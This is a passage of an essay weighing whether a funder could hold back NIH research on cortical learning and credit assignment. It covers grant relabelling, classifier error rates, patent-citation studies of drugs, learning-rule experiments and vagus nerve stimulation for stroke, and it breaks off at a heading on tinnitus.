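At least two thirds of the calls had no money set aside for them, but scientists still answered them in large numbers. NIH might therefore be able to reduce research on cortical learning somewhat by advertising an interest in something else, without refusing any grants. But it now issues few calls of any kind. In *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026), a former official writing as formernih counted 756 in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in 2026 up to 15 March. The trend that Busse and colleagues found may not have continued after this change, or after the fall in new neuroscience grants that The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* (2025) reports.

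Lauer (2025), *Absolute and Relative Declines in National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funded Basic Science Publications*, reports the steepest decline. Among more than 2.2 million NIH-funded papers, the share reporting basic science fell from nearly 60 per cent in 1990 to 24 per cent in 2024. The number of basic papers rose after Congress doubled NIH's budget around the turn of the century, though more slowly than the number of human-focused papers, and then fell after the budget shocks of 2011 to 2013. Busse and colleagues doubt that budgets fully explain the shift they measured, since it began before the doubling and did not change noticeably with the 2013 cuts. The two findings are compatible because Lauer's point about the shocks concerns the number of basic papers, while Busse and colleagues' concerns the mix of research.

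Lauer's 24 per cent is harder to reconcile with NIH's own figure. In *Applied research won't flourish without basic science*, NIH's leaders put basic research at about 51 per cent of its annual budget. Lauer's figure is a share of papers, not money, and a dollar may fund more papers in one field than in another. The definitions probably differ too. Lauer contrasts basic papers with human-focused ones, so the experiment on sleeping students would presumably not count as basic, but a funder who classified research by purpose would count it as basic because it isn't aimed at a disease. Two officials told to cut basic research by a tenth could therefore defensibly choose quite different projects to cut.

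### Relabelling

None of these analyses can reliably show whether scientists changed their experiments or only their abstracts. When NINDS received fewer basic applications, some scientists may have given up basic work because they wrongly believed it would score badly. Others may have continued the same experiments but described them as disease research.

NIH gave them a reason to do so. In older advice, it told applicants to "explain the potential impact on public health" and to remember that people who read the title, abstract and relevance statement might not be scientists. The software searches these texts, among others, so an applicant who followed the advice would also have changed the project's labels, whether or not she meant to.

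In *Policies to increase the social value of science and the scientist satisfaction*, a survey of Harvard bioscientists, 52.7 per cent disagreed at least in part that sections on future health benefits make a basic project more likely to benefit public health. Another 35 per cent agreed in part, and 12.3 per cent agreed completely.

In 2016 the leaders of NIH replied to these complaints in a letter to *Science*, rejecting the idea that the agency's interest in basic science was "flagging". They also revised the instructions for the relevance statement, which some scientists feared required every project to promise an immediate benefit to public health, to make clear that NIH supports basic biological research. Lauer signed the letter, but nine years later his own count of papers supported the scientists who had been worried.

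The revised instructions removed one reason to emphasise disease, but others remain. NIH says in its May 2026 post that the mental health institute prioritises fundamental research that is more likely to help develop future treatments. Busse and colleagues warn that scientists who feel this pressure may redirect their research, and that tacking a clinical experiment onto a fundamental biology project is unlikely to improve the project.

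### What a cut would do to the labels

At present, applicants may benefit from writing about disease and are not penalized for writing about learning. If a funder started refusing research on learning algorithms, phrases such as "learning rule" and "credit assignment" would hurt an application. The laboratory that studies whiskers could drop them and write about recovering the sense of touch after a stroke, without changing its experiments. The funder would mostly reject scientists who described their work candidly. A few years later, its records would show less research on learning and more on stroke, but it would not know how much of the learning research had stopped.

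Some laboratories would make real changes, such as adding a group of mice that had had strokes. This might help patients, but the laboratories would still record from healthy mice.

Sorting grants by keyword can catch unrelated research. According to a legal complaint described in The Transmitter (2025), the Trump administration rescinded hundreds of grants related to diversity or gender in 2025, including grants that contained words such as "diversity", "equity" and "sex". Neuroscientists routinely write about the diversity of cell types and report the sex of their mice. Similarly, a search for "memory" would find research on memory T cells, which help the body fight off infections it has had before, and a search for "learning" would find projects that use machine learning to read brain scans.

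Better software would avoid many of these mistakes. NIH's thesaurus is already designed to distinguish surgical operations from mathematical ones. NIH also has a newer system that uses AI to group awards by theme and experts to check the labels. A language model that read the whole application would be less likely to misclassify it than a list of words, because scientists have to describe their experiments in enough detail to satisfy reviewers. It could recognise the whisker experiment under almost any title. But the funder would still have to specify whether an Alzheimer's study that records from healthy mice counts as research on learning.

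### A classifier with invented numbers

Even an accurate classifier would often flag the wrong grants, because only a small share of grants fund research on learning algorithms. Suppose a funder has 10,000 grants, of which 300 study learning algorithms, and its classifier flags 90 per cent of those 300 and 5 per cent of the other 9,700. It would flag 270 grants correctly and 485 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
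|---|---|---|---|
| Studies learning algorithms | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Studies something else | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

Only 270 of the 755 flags are correct, about 36 per cent. If the funder cancelled every grant on the list, it would stop nearly two harmless grants for each one it meant to stop. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 30 of the 9,700 other grants, an error rate of about 0.3 per cent.

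A classifier is also more likely to confuse research on learning with work that resembles it, such as studies of memory loss in Alzheimer's, relearning to speak after a stroke, or addiction. Much of the 485 could therefore be disease research of the kind the funder had promised to spare.

The funder could ask people to check the list. Reading 755 applications is manageable for an agency that already sends every application to reviewers, and careful readers would remove most of the obvious mistakes. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against automatic cancellation but a weak one against cuts made by experts. How well the experts did would depend on whether they agreed about borderline cases. None of the portfolio analyses includes a figure for that agreement, because none was designed to pick out research on learning algorithms.

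Relabelling would make the experts' job harder. If applicants learned which phrases to avoid and the classifier then caught only half of the 300, it would flag 635 grants, 150 of them (24 per cent) correctly. The experts would never see the other 150 unless they also read the 9,365 grants it had not flagged.

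## How often new drugs rest on basic research

A funder that could identify every grant on the brain's learning algorithms would still have to estimate what patients would lose if it cancelled them. Economists have tried to measure how much new drugs owe to public research, usually by following references from a drug back to the grants behind it. Their studies cover NIH research as a whole, not research on learning in particular, but they are the largest body of evidence on how often drug companies use basic findings.

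### From a drug to a grant

Researchers can trace a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its patents, then to the journal articles those patents cite, and finally to the NIH grants that paid for the articles. The maker of a conventional drug has to list the patents that protect it, and the FDA publishes them in a directory known as the Orange Book. Scientists with NIH money are supposed to name the grant in their articles, and an NIH database matches articles to grants.

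Gleevec, a leukaemia drug first approved in 2001, came from research on the abnormal protein that causes the disease. In Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, Brian Druker, who developed the drug, traces it further back, to techniques for staining chromosomes and for cloning and mapping genes, and a patent is unlikely to cite all of that work.

Economists call the link between a drug and an NIH grant direct if the drug's own patent acknowledges the grant, and indirect if the patent only cites an article the grant funded. Indirect links are much more common. In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) examined 365,380 grants, almost all those NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007. About 8 per cent led directly to a patent, while 31 per cent produced an article that a company's patent later cited.

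### If NIH had been 40 per cent smaller

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cut NIH's budget by about 40 per cent. Four economists, Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, studied how such a cut would have affected drug development if NIH had made it decades earlier. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarises their study, which appeared in *Science*. Because NIH ranked applications by priority after peer review, the team could identify the bottom 40 per cent of the grants it funded between 1980 and 2007. A smaller NIH would presumably have rejected these, so the team called them "at-risk" grants.

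They then looked for links between those grants and 557 small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023. Small-molecule drugs are fairly simple chemical compounds that patients often take as pills. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts.

| Link to NIH research | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent cites an NIH-funded article | 331 | 59% |
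| A patent cites an article from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |
| A patent acknowledges NIH support directly | 40 | 7% |
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant directly | 14 | 3% |

The figure of 286, which has attracted the most attention, is easy to overinterpret. Patents cite articles for many reasons, some of them legal, and the four economists say that a citation does not prove the drug depended on the research. A drug is also counted if its patents cite just one at-risk article. Suppose a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded articles, and a cut removes each with a probability of 40 per cent. The chance that all four survive is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent, so 87 per cent of such drugs would lose at least one. Among the 331 drugs whose patents cite NIH-funded work, the actual share with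 at least one at-risk citation is 86 per cent (286 drugs). A random cut to grants might therefore have produced much the same result.

The team set the threshold of a quarter to find drugs that relied more heavily on at-risk research. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports this result and gives several reasons why the study may understate NIH's role. The study's grant data stop in 2007, so it misses later research that contributed to drugs approved up to 2023. It does not estimate how many scientists would have left research for lack of a grant. It also follows citations only one step, from patent to article. As Good Science Project points out, the patents on the first sickle cell treatment to use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, do not cite the early-1990s research on microbes that eventually led to it. A discovery about how the cortex assigns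 credit would probably pass through several other laboratories before it reached a drug company, and this method would miss it.

In this scenario, grants were cut by review score rather than by subject. The at-risk grants came from every field that NIH funds, so they show what might have been lost in a general budget cut, but not what would be lost by cutting research on learning specifically. A funder who cut by subject would cancel the best-reviewed work on learning along with the weakest, which could make the loss per grant larger. But the funder could spend the money on disease research instead, whereas in the economists' scenario the money disappears.

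### Spending on targets and spending on drugs

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein in the body. Scientists often study the target for decades before anyone designs a drug for it. In *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023) measured NIH spending on both target research and drug research without using patents. They searched PubMed for the names of 356 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2019 and the drugs' 217 known targets, then added up the NIH funding for the articles they found.

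NIH had funded research related to 354 of the 356 drugs. The exceptions were a laxative and a drug that binds metals. NIH spent $187 billion on this research, 83 per cent of it on the drugs' targets and 17 per cent on the drugs themselves. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* (Zhou, Jackson and Ledley, 2023) puts NIH's later spending on trials at only 3.3 per cent of its spending on a slightly larger set of drugs and their targets. For the drugs whose trials it helped to fund, NIH spent on average about a tenth as much on trials as companies typically spend.

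The 83 per cent figure uses a somewhat different definition of basic research from other studies. Galkina Cleary and colleagues counted an article as basic if it turned up in a search for a drug's target but not in a search for the drug itself. A clinical trial of a failed drug aimed at the same target would therefore count as basic. Some searches also returned articles with little connection to the target, and the team removed the most extreme results when it calculated average costs.

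Perampanel, an epilepsy drug from that decade, blocks the AMPA receptor, a protein that carries most of the fast signals between neurons. Synapses grow stronger during learning partly by adding AMPA receptors, so a search for the receptor's name would return many articles on synaptic plasticity. All of them would count as research behind the drug, whether or not its inventors had read any. A chemist designing such a drug needs to know the receptor's structure and its part in seizures, but probably doesn't need to know the rule that determines which synapses gain receptors. Spending totals combine these two kinds of knowledge, which a funder would be trying to separate.

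NIH grantees rarely control the drugs that draw on their research. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* (Ledley and Galkina Cleary, 2023) found that NIH-funded patents protected only 34 of 313 recent drugs. Companies mostly learn from published research and patent their own inventions. If NIH stopped funding that research, companies might not replace it. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on NIH funding, cites several studies suggesting that NIH spending encourages private medical research rather than displacing it, but adds that the question needs stronger evidence. Research on learning may be a partial exception, since investors in brain-inspired AI already fund some of it. They would have little reason to look for epilepsy drugs in the results, so a cut at NIH could end the medical use of this research while the work on AI continued.

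### Are basic grants less useful?

Defenders of basic research often say that it eventually produces the most important treatments. Critics reply that research aimed at a disease is more likely to help people who have it. Li and colleagues tested both views by sorting the 365,380 grants in their study in several ways, including whether the abstract mentioned a disease, whether it concerned humans, and whether NIH had asked for research on the subject. Among grants whose abstracts mentioned a disease, 35 per cent led to an article that a patent cited, compared with 30 per cent of the other grants.

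Grants that didn't concern humans were as likely to be cited by a patent as those that did. Research on simple organisms that wasn't aimed at a disease was almost as likely to be cited as research on more complex animals. This matters here because some scientists study learning in flies and worms. Counting only patents for approved drugs, the disease and non-disease grants led to similar numbers. The non-disease grants seemed to take longer, but they kept leading to new drug patents after the number from disease grants had levelled off.

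This evidence supports basic research less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Suppose a funder cancelled 1,000 grants whose abstracts mention no disease and spent the money on 1,000 whose abstracts do. On these averages, the number of grants leading to a patent citation would rise from 300 to 350. If the same held for research on learning, a funder could move the money to disease research, and patients might lose no benefit that can be measured by patent citations.

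Disease research uses basic findings, but the method credits only the articles that a patent cites. If a patent cites a study of Alzheimer's that relied on an earlier discovery about healthy synapses, the grant for the discovery gets no credit. Moving a lot of money out of basic research could therefore make disease research less productive. The averages also cover everything from cell division to bacterial enzymes, and nobody knows whether research on cortical learning does better or worse than the rest. The disease label comes from the abstract, so applicants who relabelled basic projects as disease research would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

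Other studies disagree about where basic research has its effect. Sampat describes a 2007 paper by Andrew Toole, who compared NIH spending in seven areas of medicine with later spending by drug companies and found a stronger effect from basic than from clinical research. In 2012 Margaret Blume-Kohout found that more NIH money for a disease was followed by more drugs entering early trials, but she found no reliable effect on late trials, which drugs must usually pass before they can be sold. Both researchers acknowledged that something else, such as a scientific breakthrough, could have attracted public and private money at the same time.

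### Benefits that land in another disease

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found a way around that problem. In the years they studied, each NIH institute funded applications roughly in order of score until its money ran out. Applications just above the cutoff were about as good as those just below it, so research areas that happened to have more applications just above it received extra money by chance. The team compared the patents that companies later obtained in these areas with those in areas where more applications fell just below the cutoff.

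They estimated that an extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to five. A simpler comparison of funding and patents gave 3.6 with less uncertainty, but it does less to rule out hidden causes. Both estimates concern small changes to a large budget, so they cannot show what would happen if a whole field lost its funding.

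The team also sorted the patents by disease area. The same $10 million led to about 1.4 more patents in the disease area of the institute that funded the research and 2.2 in other areas. (The two figures come from separate calculations, so they do not add up to 2.7.) The study's example is a cancer grant for work on cell division in frog embryos, which might also help people who study how tissue regenerates. However, the team treated each NIH institute as one disease area. Memory research funded by the mental health institute would therefore count as crossing into another disease area if it helped someone design an Alzheimer's drug, although a neurologist might not find the connection surprising.

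A funder that judged learning research by its stated disease would therefore miss much of its medical value. An institute for mental health might cancel a study of cortical plasticity because it seemed to offer little to people with schizophrenia, without considering its value for stroke or chronic pain. Dangerous knowledge is also harder to separate from useful knowledge when findings spread between fields. If a result from an addiction laboratory can help a company that makes epilepsy drugs, it can presumably also help someone trying to work out how the striatum learns.

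### Brain disorders are a poor fit for the method

None of the headline figures separates drugs for the brain from drugs for cancer or infections. The Orange Book also leaves out many treatments for brain disorders, including devices, such as the electrodes implanted to control tremor in Parkinson's, and antibodies, such as lecanemab, an Alzheimer's treatment that the FDA approved in 2023. Surgical techniques, speech therapy after a stroke and psychotherapy for anxiety are missing too. This gap matters more for research on learning than for most subjects, because a patient who relearns to speak relies directly on the brain's ability to change. A study of drug patents will miss any benefit that learning research may have had in helping therapists design better exercises.

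*The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding*, which also uses patents to connect grants to products, warns that this method may overstate NIH's contribution because some of the patents may have little or nothing to do with the product. Nobody has shown whether overstatement or understatement is the larger error for brain disorders.

RAND's *Mental Health Retrosight* (2013) comes closer to the subject because it studied research on a single psychiatric disorder, schizophrenia. Its researchers followed the effects of 18 well-known projects from about 20 years earlier by interviewing the scientists and reading what had come of the work. They also traced six current treatments or advances in care back to their origins. They concluded that clinical research had done more for patients over those 20 years than basic research, and advised funders who wanted to help patients within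 20 years to concentrate on clinical work.

RAND's study is better evidence about schizophrenia than an average over all drugs, because interviews can reveal influences that patents leave out. But its sample of prominent projects is small, and 20 years is a short time for basic research. A project that started to have an effect in its eighteenth year would have looked like a near failure to RAND's team. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that cuts made today would begin to affect new medicines in about 15 years, with the effects growing after that.

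Two other findings complicate any plan to separate basic from disease research. RAND found that people who worked across disciplines, or between the laboratory and the clinic, produced wider benefits. A rule that made scientists choose one side would discourage such people. RAND also found that committed individuals with patients' needs in mind had often driven new treatments forward, and it advised funders to identify and support them. People's motives may therefore be useful to funders, at least for predicting who will turn a finding into a treatment.

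### Has neuroscience produced many cures?

Nicole Rust, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies memory, argues in *Elusive Cures* (2025) that decades of discoveries about the brain have led to far fewer treatments than scientists expected. Many drugs for mental illness are still based on ones that doctors found by chance in the 1950s, when they knew very little about how the brain works. Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, estimated in a 2017 interview with *Wired* that the institute had spent about $20 billion on the neuroscience and genetics of mental disorders in his time there. He doubted that this had reduced suicides or hospital stays or helped more people recover.

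The Treatment Advocacy Center's *Reform Priorities* urges the same institute to do more for people with severe mental illness. The group accepts that basic research may one day lead to new drugs, but says such research does little for people who have symptoms now. It cites a study of schizophrenia that looks back 20 years, apparently RAND's, so its argument is not independent evidence.

If the sceptics are right, a funder might think it could cut research on learning with little harm to medicine. The tracing studies do not refute the sceptics, who ask how much research led to a treatment, because those studies mostly start from successful drugs and find public research behind nearly all of them. Li and colleagues also started from the research and found that only about 5 per cent of NIH grants, across all of medicine, had produced an article cited in a patent for a marketed drug. Nearly every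 new drug can therefore have NIH research behind it even though most grants have no such link to a drug.

Suicides and hospital stays also depend on whether people can find a doctor, afford treatment and keep a home, so an institute could discover an excellent drug without much improving those figures. This is a better reply to Insel than saying that the brain is harder to study than most organs or that treatments take a long time to arrive. The point about time is less convincing because neuroscientists have had large budgets for several decades, long enough for the early work to pay off.

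Insel's complaint was about research on the biology and genetics of mental disorders, most of which a funder would classify as disease research and spare. It is a reason to doubt that such research brings quick benefits, but it is not evidence that research on normal learning does worse. Lewis-Fernández, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, in *Rethinking funding priorities in mental health research*, also deal mainly with research on illness. They recommend balancing long-term work on the mechanisms of disease with short-term work on prevention and treatment, and warn that favouring one area could reduce the returns from all of them.

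Rust argues that cures are lacking because scientists have too often treated a brain disorder as a row of dominoes, in which they need only find the first one to fall and prop it up. She thinks the brain behaves more like the weather, with so many interacting parts that a change in one place can have unexpected effects elsewhere. To treat it, scientists would need to understand how whole circuits behave and adapt, and learning is one of the main ways circuits adapt. A funder who accepted her explanation would probably spend more on systems neuroscience, including some of the research that Byrnes wants to delay.

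## Cortical learning and credit assignment: the experiments and the treatments

Patent citations can link a drug to a grant, but they can't show what kind of knowledge the drug's inventors used. This matters for research on learning. A therapist who wants a stroke patient to use her hand again needs the patient's brain to change its connections, and would welcome a way to speed this up. But the therapist may not need to know the rule that determines which connections change and by how much, which is what Byrnes wants scientists to leave alone. If treatments need only a way to trigger plasticity, a funder could hold back research on the rule with little harm to patients.

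### A network with four connections

Credit assignment is easiest to follow in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an input unit sends a signal of 1 to two middle units, A and B, through connections that each have a strength of 0.5. A connects to the output unit with a strength of 0.8 and B with a strength of −0.4, so activity in B lowers the output. Each unit's activity is the sum of the signals it receives. A and B both have an activity of 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.8.

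An engineer would correct every connection with the same rule:

weight change = learning rate × error at the receiving unit × input

A small learning rate, say 0.1, keeps the network from overshooting. The connections from A and B to the output each change by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.04. The connections into A and B are harder to correct because nobody has specified what A and B should have done. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, calculates their shares of the error by passing the output's error back through the connections. A's share is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and B's is 0.8 × −0.4, or −0.32. The rule therefore strengthens the connection into A by 0.064 and weakens the connection into B by 0.032. After all four changes, the output rises from 0.2 to about 0.31, and further rounds bring it close to 1.

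Engineers train large language models with a much bigger version of this procedure, but neurons may be unable to carry it out. A's share of the error depends on the strength of its connection to the output. In a brain, that strength belongs to a synapse at the far end of A's outgoing fibre, and A has no obvious way to detect it. Nerve fibres normally carry signals in one direction, so the error would need a return route with matching strengths. A computer can also stop producing answers while it passes errors back, whereas an animal has to keep seeing and moving. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) writes that many scientists have believed backpropagation is incompatible with the brain's biology ever since Francis Crick published a sceptical article in 1989.

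### A broadcast signal

A simpler rule uses only what is available at the synapse, plus one signal that reaches all the synapses in a region:

weight change = learning rate × sender's activity × receiver's activity × broadcast signal

Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule, because a synapse changes only if both neurons are active and the broadcast signal arrives. The signal can come late, because when two neurons fire together, the synapse between them may hold a temporary chemical mark, called an eligibility trace, for up to several seconds. If a chemical such as dopamine then spreads through the region, only the marked synapses change. Learning a tennis serve requires something like this trace, since the ball lands well after the neurons behind the serve have fired. According to O'Reilly, experimenters have found that dopamine and similar chemicals act on eligibility traces in the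 basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, and more recently in the cortex.

In the small network, A and B received the same input and were equally active, so a broadcast signal would change the connections into them by the same amount. If both grew by 0.064 and nothing else changed, the output would rise from 0.2 to only 0.226. Backpropagation would raise it to 0.264 by changing the same two connections. A broadcast rule can still learn, because neurons are unreliable. On some attempts A happens to fire more than usual, the result is better, and the connection into A gains more. But this takes many attempts, and more as the network grows. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in MIT's account of his research that learning from broadcast chemicals works but is inefficient, because all the neurons get the same signal.

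### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

Dopamine provides the best evidence for a broadcast signal. Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys while giving them drops of juice. When juice arrived unexpectedly, the neurons fired a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the light triggered the burst instead of the juice. If Schultz then withheld the juice, the neurons briefly fell silent when it should have arrived.

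In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matched a quantity from temporal difference learning, a method that computer scientists had developed for machines:

prediction error = reward now + reward expected from here on − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the light comes at random, so the monkey expects roughly nothing beforehand. When the light appears, the prediction error is 0 + 1 − 0, or 1, and the neurons fire a burst. When the juice arrives, it is 1 + 0 − 1, or zero. If no juice comes, it is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1, and the neurons fall silent. (The full formula also discounts rewards that are further off.)

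Schultz's recordings could not prove that the bursts cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether they do. A rat normally ignores a new cue if an older cue already predicts the reward, because nothing surprising happens. But when the team used light to activate dopamine neurons just as the expected reward arrived, the rats learned about the new cue.

This research did little to speed up AI, at least at first, because the formula came from computer science. It also leaves most of credit assignment unexplained. A burst of dopamine signals that an outcome was better than expected, but it reaches so many synapses that it does little to identify the ones responsible.

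### A different signal for each neuron

Harnett's laboratory looked for more precise feedback in the cortex. In most tasks, such feedback is very hard to find because nobody knows whether a particular neuron should fire more or less. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity directly into an action outside the body. The researchers chose how each neuron would affect that action.

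In each of six mice, the researchers chose eight or ten neurons in the cortex and randomly made half of them helpers and half hinderers. Activity in the helpers turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the hinderers turned it away. The mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. Over two weeks of training the mice improved, mainly by reducing the hinderers' activity.

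The team also measured activity in each neuron's far dendrites, the branches where theorists had long expected teaching signals to arrive, and compared it with activity near the cell body. When the pattern turned towards the target, the signals in the far dendrites were relatively large in the helpers and relatively small in the hinderers. When it turned away, the reverse happened. A broadcast signal would have affected both groups of neurons alike. In other mice, the team activated inhibitory cells that quieten these dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn.

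The signals were faint, and a computer program that compared their size in the far dendrites with their size near the cell body could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded attempts only 63 per cent of the time just after they ended and 57 per cent of the time just before. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, and they acknowledge that some of this activity may help the mouse with the task at that moment rather than change its synapses. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The experiment is good evidence that cortical neurons receive individual feedback, but it does not reveal the rule that turns the feedback into learning.

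Harnett hopes to find out how the cortex learns and whether the answer can help build better brain-inspired AI. This is clearly the kind of research that Byrnes would like delayed. The mice were healthy, and the experiment was not designed to study a particular disease.

### O'Reilly's theory

O'Reilly believes he has already found the cortex's learning rule. He sets three criteria for any explanation of how the cortex learns: it must approximate a general-purpose learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, run on circuits the brain is known to have, and explain in detail how the chemistry works. He concludes, in what he calls a deliberately provocative spirit, that only his own theory meets all three.

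In this theory, the cortex learns by predicting, about five times a second, what will happen next. Many areas of the cortex together produce a prediction in part of the thalamus, through large numbers of ordinary connections. About a tenth of a second later, a few very strong connections fire in a burst and replace the prediction with what happened. The thalamus passes both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other. Cortical neurons excite each other in both directions, so any difference between the prediction and the outcome spreads through the network.

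Each synapse then follows a rule that needs no separate error signal:

weight change = (sender × receiver during the outcome) − (sender × receiver during the prediction)

In the small network, the prediction was 0.2 and the outcome was 1. Suppose the output unit also connects back to A and B, with strengths similar to those of the forward connections. When the outcome pushes the output up, A becomes more active and B less active. The connection into A therefore grows and the connection into B shrinks, as they do under backpropagation. O'Reilly showed in 1996 that the changes also closely match backpropagation's in larger networks. Dopamine neurons signal the error by how fast they fire, but in this theory no neuron has to represent it.

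In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the incoming fibres and the receiving neuron together for a fifth of a second, at a low or high level in each half of that time, and repeated this ten times. About half an hour later they measured how strongly the neuron responded. The older theory in the table is Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection.

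| Activity in the two halves | O'Reilly's prediction | Hebbian prediction | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | Strengthens | Same as high, then low | 42% stronger |
| High, then low | Weakens | Same as low, then high | 27% weaker |
| Low throughout | No change | Least strengthening, or weakening | No reliable change (+12%) |
| High throughout | No change | Most strengthening | No reliable change (+9%) |

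The result for high activity throughout is the most informative, because that condition had the most total activity but little or no effect. Still, each average comes from only 11 to 18 cells, so the team could have missed a modest change. The slices came from the hippocampus of very young mice, whereas O'Reilly's claim is about the cortex. The theory also requires an enzyme that strengthens synapses to respond faster than a competing enzyme that weakens them, which Jang and colleagues present as a prediction still to be tested. O'Reilly's theory therefore meets his third criterion only provisionally.

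Other laboratories have different answers. Francioni and colleagues think feedback reaches separate branches of the neuron, and they call separation in time, which computers use, biologically implausible. O'Reilly's theory depends on separation in time, and he doubts that the cortex, with its heavily interconnected neurons, could keep separate channels for errors. The Costa group at the University of Oxford proposes that neurons in the upper layers of the cortex make predictions, while a deeper layer supplies the actual outcome for comparison.

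O'Reilly argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation, which every AI company already uses, and he thinks it increasingly unlikely that anyone will find a more powerful algorithm. If he is right, the case for secrecy is weaker. Developers might still copy other features of the brain, such as two-way connections, which O'Reilly's website, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, describes as central to his simulation of the cortex and rare in current AI. But his theory and simulation are already public. A funder who holds back this research would protect more if O'Reilly is wrong and the cortex uses something that AI lacks.

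Astera and NIH funded the slice experiment. The letters in the NIH grant number indicate the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, so a funder who spared all research funded by the disease institutes would have spared this experiment too.

### From rats hearing tones to stroke patients

The clearest case of a treatment that came from research on cortical learning began with healthy rats, as Hays, Rennaker and Kilgard (2025) recount in *Advice for translational neuroscience*. In the 1990s Michael Kilgard was a graduate student under Michael Merzenich, a pioneer of research on cortical plasticity. They played sounds to rats while electrically stimulating the nucleus basalis, a structure deep in the brain that controls the release of acetylcholine, another broadcast chemical. The stimulation made the cortex ready to change, and the sound determined what changed. When they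 paired the stimulation with low sounds, more neurons in the cortex came to respond to low sounds, and when they paired it with a sequence of sounds, more came to respond to that sequence.

Reaching the nucleus basalis in a patient would require an electrode deep in the brain. Kilgard, by then at the University of Texas at Dallas, chose a less invasive target, the vagus nerve in the neck. Other scientists had found that stimulating it could improve memory, and surgeons had been implanting vagus stimulators for epilepsy since the 1990s. In 2011 his laboratory reported that short bursts of vagus stimulation, paired with tones, changed the rats' hearing areas about as much as the deep electrode had. The team then paired the bursts with movements, and from 2013 showed that rats with strokes recovered better when they trained with stimulation.

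The company MicroTransponder licensed the method and paid for the main trial in people. Dawson, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Paired with Rehabilitation for Upper Limb Motor Function*, enrolled 108 people with a weak arm, on average more than three years after a stroke. Surgeons implanted a stimulator in each patient. The patients then did 18 sessions of hard practice over six weeks, reaching for objects, opening containers and pretending to eat. A therapist triggered the device with each repetition, which gave 53 of the patients a half-second burst of stimulation and the other 55 none. Neither patients nor therapists knew who was in which group.

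On a 66-point scale of arm function, patients who received stimulation gained 5.0 points and the others gained 2.4. Three months later, 47 per cent of the stimulated group had improved by at least six points, which the researchers considered meaningful, compared with 24 per cent of the control group. Doctors would therefore have to treat about four people for one more to improve that much. MicroTransponder also helped write the article but had no part in collecting or interpreting the data. The FDA approved the device in August 2021, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Approves Stroke Rehabilitation System* (2021). Practical Neurology's *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Paired With Rehabilitation Yields Sustained Upper Limb Recovery* (2025) reports that a later analysis of the trial found lasting gains.

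Developing the treatment required knowing that a well-timed release of certain chemicals makes the cortex change in response to whatever the patient is practising. In terms of the three-factor rule, the device triggers the broadcast signal and practice activates the right synapses. Nobody had to know how the brain divides credit among those synapses, because the patient's brain does that during practice.

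The team's search for the best settings confirms this. Hays and colleagues had theories in mind, including the eligibility trace, but describe their experiments as "ultimately pragmatic". They changed one setting at a time, recorded when the treatment stopped working, and found that moderate stimulation works better than weak or strong stimulation. The settings carried over directly to the stroke patients, who received the same current, pulse rate and burst length listed in the table of rat experiments in *Research advances in the application of vagus nerve electrical stimulation*. *Local activation of α2 adrenergic receptors is required for vagus nerve stimulation* describes the mechanism behind the effect of stimulation as poorly understood, though experiments had shown that damage to the brain's acetylcholine, serotonin or noradrenaline systems blocks the change in the cortex.

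Much of the money for finding the settings came from DARPA's Targeted Neuroplasticity Training programme, which aimed to help healthy people learn skills faster. Hays and colleagues write that ordinary funders would never have supported such repetitive experiments. A funder who cut research on normal learning would probably have cut both this programme and the original work on rats, even though neither was meant to find the brain's full learning algorithm.

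### The failure in tinnitus

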